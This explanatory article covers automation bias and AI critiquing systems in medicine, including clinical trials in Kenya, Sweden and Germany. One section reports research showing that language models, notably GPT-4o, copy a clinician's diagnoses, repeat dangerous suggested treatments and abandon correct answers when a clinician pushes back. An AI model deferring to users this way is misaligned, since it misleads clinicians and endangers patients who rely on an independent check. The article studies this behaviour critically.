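How much people rely on a machine's advice can vary greatly with the task and who performs it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them on average. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied little on AI advice. The dermatologists were doing familiar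 specialist work, while the nurses were judging short written cases with little to check the advice against. Experience has a similar effect within a single task. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 among students. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Experts are still susceptible, however, and even the most experienced mammogram readers did badly when the advice was wrong.

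The effort it takes to reject a machine's advice may matter as much as how the interface presents that advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they already had a more favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make disagreeing harder, because users can accept a suggestion with one click but must fill in a form to object.

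There is less evidence on accountability, and much of it predates current AI. For older kinds of automation, researchers have proposed reducing automation bias by making people more accountable for their decisions. This may help if it gives a busy person a reason to look again. But if a hospital holds a nurse answerable for every approval and requires a written justification only when she objects, it still makes approving easier than objecting.

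## What changes when the machine checks the person?

In most of the failures described so far, the person saw the machine's answer before reaching one of their own. When the roles are reversed, the person does the work first and the machine then checks it for mistakes. The software can be the same in both arrangements, but its errors affect the result in different ways.

### How the check runs

Suppose a physician is about to order a large dose of fluid for a patient like the woman in Henderson.

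1. The physician commits to an answer by entering the order.
2. The software compares the order with the patient's record and with its own medical knowledge, such as a rule that large volumes of fluid are dangerous in kidney failure.
3. If it finds no conflict, it shows nothing. If it finds one, it raises an alert that names the problem, in this case that the patient is on dialysis.
4. The physician changes the order, keeps it or looks for more evidence.

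The commitment in step 1 matters because whatever appears on the screen easily sways a physician whose opinion is only half-formed. Requiring people to think before they see advice is one kind of "cognitive forcing". The commitment also records what the physician would have done alone, so the hospital can count how often the software helped and how often it did harm.

This should work better than approving a machine's proposal, for two reasons. The physician bases her judgement on the patient rather than a draft, so her mistakes and the software's should have less in common, although both may still depend on the same record. The software's failures also do less harm. A wrong treatment proposed by an AI-first system goes ahead unless somebody notices. If a critiquing system misses an error, the physician's order goes ahead just as it would have without the software. If it objects to a correct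 order, she loses some time, but the patient is harmed only if she changes the order in response.

She might still defer to the alert, though, because automated advice can sway people even after they have committed to an answer. The dermatology physicians in the last section all answered before seeing the language model's answer, and they still changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A physician who counts on the software to catch her mistakes may also take less care over the order, and then treat the absence of an alert as approval.

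### Critiquing systems since the 1980s

The idea is older than most clinical AI. In 1983 Perry Miller published a paper on ATTENDING, an anaesthesia program that critiqued the plan a physician entered for managing a patient. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, credits Miller with first using "critic" for such software, in 1986.

Irandoust defines a critic as a system that takes a description of the problem and the user's own solution, and comments on that solution. An expert system, the usual form of medical AI at the time, takes only the description and produces a solution itself. Its users have to accept or reject an answer they did not help work out and may not fully understand, as nurses who review AI-generated orders do today.

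Other researchers worked on the same problem. In 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe dealt with conflicts between an advice-giving program and competent users who preferred their own plans (Hagglund, 1993, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*). The hospital system HELP raised alerts when it detected a reason not to give a treatment, although its designers did not think of it as a critic. Outside medicine, CRITTER commented on the designs of digital circuits. More recent examples include AI Consult, a language model that reviews clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics, and software that rereads cancer screening images.

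Hagglund distinguishes two ways for software to critique a user's solution. The differential approach works out or looks up a standard solution and reports where the user's differs. The analytical approach examines aspects of the user's solution directly, so it can be useful with partial knowledge. An analytical critic can warn about giving fluids to a patient with failing kidneys without being able to diagnose sepsis, whereas an expert system is of no practical use until its knowledge is reasonably complete. But Hagglund thought a critic was typically harder to build, because it has to respond sensibly to many different solutions, not just produce one. Language models have weakened that objection, since they can comment on almost any plan a person writes down.

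A critic can also comment before the work is finished. The dissertation *Critiquing* (1996) describes TraumaTIQ, which evaluated a physician's plan during the care of injured patients and tried to intervene before a problem occurred. This resembles the airline routine in which the monitoring pilot checks what the other pilot intends to do before they do it.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

All these systems share a weakness that Smith, McCoy and Layton call brittleness in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997). Designers cannot anticipate every situation, so the software will sometimes face one that it handles badly. The same researchers had already tested how this affects users in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial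 flying, replanned flights around bad weather on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs of the software.

- With the sketching design, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- With the route-request design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
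- With the automatic design, the pilot had both tools, and the computer displayed a route of its own at the start of each case.

The third of the four cases was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The researchers chose this case because the computer did badly on it. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, and its default settings produced an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for routes and four of the ten who saw the suggestion immediately.

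*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, puts this more strongly, saying that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference was four pilots against one, with ten pilots in each group. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever design they used, random assignment alone would have split them at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are too small to settle whether the design caused it.

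Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic design worked out more than one kind of detour in detail, compared with five of the ten who sketched, so they were not simply obeying the computer. Several of them rejected a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the computer's route, showing no sign that they had considered whether the forecast might be wrong. One of these pilots told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had found it without any suggestion, by picking one navigation point at a time and never comparing whole routes. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer.

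The first case gives firmer evidence of how the designs affected thinking. All 30 pilots went north around a storm. Of the 20 who could get routes from the computer, 18 took its suggestion to turn back toward the destination close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots made that turn, and six gave the storm more room. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, though both choices were reasonable in that case. Drawing the route had led the sketching pilots to consider uncertainty that the computer ignored. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on a map that showed how close the storm was, and some wondered aloud what would happen if it moved. Most of the other pilots looked only at the national map, where the computer's route seemed fine.

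Working by hand also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, while 19 of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route. The southern route used about 3 percent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind map. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot went so far around the storms that he used 24 percent more fuel than he would have on the more reasonable western route.

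A critic that pointed out the headwinds might have caught those mistakes, but none of the three designs included a critic. The sketching design gave feedback on a route's fuel and time but not on whether the route was wise. The experiment is therefore relevant to the first step of role reversal, in which people form their own answer, but not to the alerts that follow. Layton and colleagues did recommend trying an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing problem.

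### A critic in the blood bank

Smith later tested a critic with Stephanie Guerlain and others, in a laboratory task where a mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion. Before some transfusions, a medical technologist has to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because those antibodies can attack donor blood that carries the matching antigens. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose antigens are known and sees which ones react. A cell that carries an antigen but does not react is evidence against the matching antibody. The technologist rules out antibodies this way until the remaining ones explain all the reactions.

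In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used their critiquing software with technologists who had no decision support. The software monitored the steps as well as the final answer. For instance, if a technologist ruled out an antibody on weak evidence, the software could point that out before the mistake affected the rest of the analysis. Across four cases, the group with the software misdiagnosed much less often, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

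One of the four cases was not fully within the software's competence, and that case matters most for a final check. The technologists with the critic did better there too, but the evidence is weaker, and the paper describes the improvement only as a "trend". Still, people usually do worse when they rely on partly automated software outside its competence, and these technologists apparently did not. Guerlain and colleagues attribute this to the technologists doing the task themselves. They received each comment in the context of a step they had just taken, so they could judge whether it made sense.

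A pilot study with 32 certified technologists tested more directly whether critiquing is better than other kinds of help, because it compared two kinds of support instead of comparing support with none. In the study, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, a reissue of work from the 1990s), the computer either completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, or critiqued technologists who did the whole analysis themselves. Those who could hand over parts of the work made 29 percent more errors than those who were critiqued.

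This is the best evidence here for having the machine check the person, but antibody identification is unusually well suited to that arrangement because it has a standard procedure, and a program can recognise many departures from it. Software has no such procedure to follow when a physician is working out why a patient is tired and losing weight.

### A trial that favours neither order

The main counter-evidence comes from medical diagnosis with a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 US physicians in December 2024 and January 2025 with a customised version of GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 saw the model's diagnoses and recommended next steps before giving their own. In the person-first group, 43 answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google,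 then saw the model's answer and could revise theirs. In both groups, the system could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

The AI-first group scored 85 percent, the person-first group 82 percent, and physicians using only conventional resources 75 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.0 percentage point difference between the AI-first and person-first groups ran from 1.7 points in favour of person-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions a clinician would act on.

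The 75 percent comes from the first answers of the person-first group, before they saw the model's. When those physicians revised their answers after seeing the model's, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Answering first therefore did not prevent the model's answers from misleading some of them.

This result doesn't show that AI-first is safer. The model was good at these cases, and alone it scored slightly higher than either group of physicians did with its help, although that difference could be chance. When the advice is mostly right, the best order is the one that leads physicians to adopt the most of it. The same order would presumably lead them to adopt bad advice too, but nobody planted errors in the model's answers to test this. The pilots flying to San Antonio, by contrast, had a computer that was wrong.

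The software in the person-first arrangement also gave every physician a full set of diagnoses, whether or not it disagreed with theirs, so it was not a critic in the sense of the four steps above. The trial therefore compared two orders of advice rather than comparing advice with alerts. In about 10 percent of the person-first cases, the software failed to show the table comparing the two sets of answers. Six physicians in that group did not always follow the instructions. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answer, which left the model nothing to critique. Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it appears not to support the idea that person-first is always better.

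### When the machine anchors on the person

The trial also suggested that seeing a physician's answer influenced the model's own, a problem the blood-bank software did not have. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. To check whether it did, they took 29 cases from each group and compared the model's diagnoses with the physicians' first answers. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when the model had not seen the physician's answer, and in 48 percent when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 percent.

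The model's second opinion was therefore partly copied from the physician's own. This defeats much of the purpose of having the machine check the person, because a model that repeats the physician's mistake can't flag it. The physician then takes the model's agreement as confirmation.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to 21 configurations of eight language models, first alone and then with a simulated clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it less often than they had alone, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The clinician also proposed some potentially fatal next steps. GPT-4o repeated 30 percent of these in more than half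 of its runs, while ten of the 21 configurations repeated none of them that often.

When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of that increase was copying. Anchoring isn't inevitable, and how strong it is depends heavily on the model a hospital buys. GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared, so its results should not be taken to represent current models.

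One remedy is to have the software commit to an answer as well, by analysing the case and storing its result before it receives the physician's answer. It then compares the two. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's independent diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. The physician does not have to see the stored result before answering, so both sides can stay independent, but the model has to run twice. This works for a differential critic in Hagglund's sense, but not for an analytical critic, which has to examine the person's answer.

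Lopez and colleagues also added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to bad input while keeping the benefit of good input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

### How many alerts are right

Even an independent critic can be useless if most of its alerts are wrong. For a critic, sensitivity is the share of the person's errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of the person's correct answers that it leaves alone. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how often the person makes a mistake:

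share of alerts that are right = (error rate × sensitivity) / (error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a physician gets 5 percent of 1,000 decisions wrong. The table compares two hypothetical critics, one tuned to catch as many errors as possible and the other to avoid false alerts.

| In 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 98% |
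|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 95 | 19 |
| All alerts | 135 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 61% |

If the physician responded perfectly to every alert, the sensitive critic would leave only 10 errors instead of 20. But nobody responds perfectly. If she corrects her answer after 90 percent of the true alerts and wrongly gives way to 10 percent of the false ones, about 24 decisions end up wrong with the sensitive critic and about 25 with the other. The results are almost the same, but the sensitive critic interrupts her nearly three times as often. At two minutes per alert, that takes four and a half hours of her time instead of a little over an hour and a half.

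Those interruptions also change how she responds. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or unimportant. It is partly reasonable, because when seven of the last ten alerts were wrong, a busy person has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and dismissing it takes one click. Suppose that with the sensitive critic she comes to act on only 60 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones. About 31 of her decisions are then wrong, so more errors remain than with the less sensitive critic, even though the sensitive one detects more.

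A blood transfusion case shows how a critic can fail at the last step. SHOT's *IT errors Case Studies 2022 2025* (2026), a collection from the UK scheme for reporting transfusion hazards, includes a case involving the wrong platelet pack in which staff overrode the system's alert twice. One case can't show that fatigue was the cause, but it shows that an alert only helps if somebody acts on it.

The critic's alerts are also less likely to be right when the person is more skilled. If the physician gets only 2 percent of decisions wrong, the sensitive critic flags 16 real errors and raises 98 false alerts, so just 14 percent of its alerts are right. Experts are likely to find the same software more annoying than beginners do, because a larger share of the alerts they get are false.

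The arithmetic is more reassuring about the risk that people grow careless because they expect a critic to catch their errors. With the sensitive critic and the original response rates, her own error rate would have to rise from 5 to about 15 percent before she did worse than without it.

### When the two disagree

After an alert, the physician has to decide whether to believe her own answer or the critic's objection. Dismissing every alert would make the critic useless, while always giving way would leave the decision to the machine. In the example, an alert from the sensitive critic raises the chance that she is wrong from 5 to 30 percent, so she should look again but usually keep her answer if she finds nothing new. An alert from the more selective critic raises the chance to 61 percent, so she should doubt her answer even if she can't see what is wrong with it. Physicians seldom know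 these figures for the software they use.

Arguing with a language model may not help a clinician. Lopez and colleagues tested what happened when a simulated clinician argued for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100 percent of the time when the clinician was right and the model wrong, and 97 percent of the time when the model was right and the clinician's diagnosis was wrong but plausible. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed a wrong diagnosis only 26 to 28 percent of the time and abandoned a correct one 6 to 7 percent of the time. Because they were about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right, their agreement was some evidence that the clinician was right, but they also kept most of their wrong diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues suggest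 treating such a model as a separate second opinion rather than a discussion partner.

It is better to settle the disagreement with new evidence. A technologist can test the blood against more cells before releasing it, and a physician can examine the patient again or ask a colleague who has seen neither answer. These checks take time, which is another reason to keep false alerts down. A department might manage to send 49 disputed decisions in every 1,000 to a second physician, but it would struggle with 135.

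## Do machine second checks work in live practice?

Most of the evidence on machine critics comes from laboratories and written cases. In a working clinic, clinicians also have a queue of patients and a slow computer, and they can dismiss alerts. Primary care clinics in Kenya and breast screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have tried machine second checks under those conditions, on more than 300,000 patients in total.

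### Why a check on request was not enough

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training followed by a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers treat everything from colds to chest pain. In February 2024, Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to review visit notes. To use it, the clinician clicked a button in the electronic record, chose which part of the visit to have reviewed, and read the feedback (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

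Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, rated 85 of the tool's outputs at least 4 out of 5, and found none that was unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and they often ignored correct advice when they did. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited use to the button clinicians had to press for help, which interrupted their time with the patient. A check on request also misses the mistakes people feel confident about, because they ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

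### Checking every visit

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it ran without clinicians having to request it. Whenever a clinician finished a key field of the record and moved on, the software sent the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the clinician then saw one of three signals. The key fields covered the patient's complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medication.

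- A green tick meant no concerns.
- A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, and the clinician could choose whether to open the message.
- A red pop-up meant a safety-critical problem. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could then leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda then moved the check to after each field was filled in, when the clinician had committed to an answer but could still change it easily. But some clinicians were used to writing their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

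Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red alert to limit alert fatigue. Early versions turned red whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the way the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the rule for history and kept it for missing vital signs. After the launch, so many clinicians were using the tool at once that its advice arrived late, until engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

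### Fewer errors, once clinicians acted on the alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had the tool. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits.

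From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). In February, they had made only 4 percent fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been chance. The difference was probably small because clinicians were not acting on the alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category was still red. At the start it was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts left about as many problems unresolved as clinicians who could not.

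Penda fixed the delays and chose a strong clinician in each clinic to coach the others. Its staff discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. Because Penda made these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered most. Ranking clinicians on unresolved red alerts is also risky, because it gives them a reason to give way to an alert that is wrong.

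The share of visits in which the first signal was red also fell in the group with the tool, from 45 to 35 percent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red signal. The extra checking also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases it failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others it raised an alert that could have prevented or reduced the harm. One of those patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. Several red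 alerts had included advice to give oxygen and reassess the child's breathing, but this was in the early weeks, when alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version of the tool had raised red alerts that no clinician could see. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and they depend on staff noticing that something went wrong.

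### A trial with few failures to count

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a later study mainly to find out whether patients did better with the tool, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine. It was a cluster-randomised trial, in which the researchers assigned all of a clinician's patients to the same group. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

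The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent).

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted result favours the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08). Such a reversal is possible because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, adjusting for the clinic and the clinician makes the comparison fairer. However, an estimate that changes direction after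 adjustment is weak support for a benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), which Michigan Public republished, describes a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but gives no indication that the raw rate was higher with the tool.

With a failure rate of 2 percent, a trial of this size could easily miss the effect of a tool that prevented a fifth of all failures. If the tool had no effect, each group of about 4,700 patients would have about 94 failures. Chance alone would make the groups differ by more than about 27 failures in one trial out of 20, and more often once clustering by clinician is taken into account. Preventing a fifth of the failures would mean only about 19 fewer. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of the rate, from 2 to 1 percent. An effect that large now looks unlikely, and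 they conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was also too small to rule out rare harms from it.

### Why fewer errors need not mean better health

Most of the errors that reviewers find do no visible harm in the short term. The figures in the 2025 study imply that the physician reviewers found a treatment error in roughly 57 percent of visits without the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3 percent of those who answered in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8 percent in the group with the tool. That difference could be due to chance. Many people who visit a clinic with a fever or a sore throat recover even if the treatment is poor,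 so preventing one treatment error in eight can't change their outcomes much.

The reviewers judged care from the written record, and the tool led clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The reviewers also did not agree closely on what counted as an error. For treatment, their agreement scored 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

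Notes may have improved more than care did in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, in starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or in referring malnourished children to a nutritionist. These comparisons involved small numbers, so they could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost, so the tool probably changed some prescriptions.

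The tool could also help only if clinicians followed its advice, and the trial added no incentives for them to use it. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it, which suggests that partial compliance was a bigger problem than outright rejection.

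An outcome measure can also miss a real benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow message about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Without the message, she said, he would have gone home. His cold would presumably have cleared up within 14 days, so the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

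Patients' later choices can make inappropriate prescribing look better than appropriate prescribing. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some of the patients given an inappropriate medicine had probably come for an antibiotic and were satisfied to get it.

### Sweden: fewer readings and more cancers

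A second check is easier to evaluate in breast screening, because a biopsy can confirm a suspicion and many missed cancers are found later. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening supported by AI. In the AI-supported group, software scored the risk of each scan from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read each scan that scored 10 and one read each of the others (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

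The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. It hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. But the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so the design was only partly person-first. A radiologist who knows that a scan scored 2 may look at it less carefully.

The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the standard group's 109,692. Radiologists still found more cancers with AI, 338 compared with 262 without it, with about the same rate of false positives. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both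 groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls this 12 percent reduction clinically relevant, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish a reduction.

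The gain in sensitivity is easier to interpret in terms of numbers of women. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even allowing for chance, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a cancer one round earlier may save a woman's life, but she is treated needlessly if it would never have caused her harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, which suggests many mattered. The trial has not measured deaths, and it tested only one AI product in one country, with one type of mammography machine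 and mostly experienced radiologists.

### Germany: an alert after the radiologist says "normal"

The German PRAIM study included a purer example of the machine checking the person. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software, which included a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scan without any marks from the software. If she called it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look, and she could keep or change her assessment.

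| What happened | Scans | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all scans in the AI group |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 | 48% |
| The programme recalled the woman for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

The alerts appeared in fewer than 1 percent of scans, and about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists changed their minds after about half of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, but follow-up over two to three years should show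 this.

The same software also tagged 59 percent of the AI group's scans as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they started reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no prediction. They still found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The overall result therefore reflects both the tag and the alert, which came only after a radiologist had read the scan.

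After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate stayed about the same. The study's main weakness is that it did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group.

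The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis, weighting the scans so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI tags. Before the adjustment the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported difference depends on the weighting. It can't remove bias from anything else the radiologists saw when they chose their software. However, several alternative analyses gave similar results, and the randomised Swedish trial also found an increase. It is less clear how much the women benefited, because 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive.

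*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI and two other prospective studies into a single estimate of what AI adds, but advised readers not to use that estimate because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. In one of the other two studies, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the second it supported a radiologist who read alone.

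### Errors that people and the machine share

A second person can settle a disagreement between a person and a machine, but can't catch an error on which the two agree. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had labelled every photograph separately, without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers used these labels to work out what would have happened if the AI and one specialist had read each photograph and a second specialist had settled any disagreement.

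This rule amounts to a majority vote, so an AI error is corrected only when both specialists are right. If the AI and the first specialist both miss a diseased eye, they agree and nobody looks again. If the first specialist sees the disease, the second must see it too, or the AI's mistake stands.

The specialists rarely mistook a healthy eye for a diseased one, so they corrected most of the AI's false alarms, but they corrected far fewer of its misses. The ranges below depend on which two specialists took part.

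| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes) | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |

The specialists disagreed most about macular degeneration. One saw it in 17 percent of the photographs and another in 8 percent. Detection with the AI ranged from 84 to 95 percent of cases, depending on who worked with it, compared with 85 percent for the specialists without AI. A clinic that knew only the AI's accuracy could not predict which of these results it would get.

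The arrangement roughly halved the number of human readings. For diabetic retinopathy, its sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those of the specialists without AI. But the study was a reconstruction. In a live clinic, the second specialist might know the AI's result, which would make the votes less independent. Two of the four researchers also work for the company that makes the software.

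### What the working cases have in common

AI Consult's later version and the two screening systems check cases without waiting for someone to ask, so they can catch errors the clinician does not suspect. They also show their most detailed comments after the clinician has formed an answer but before that answer takes effect. Penda's experience at the pharmacy door suggests that this interval can be short.

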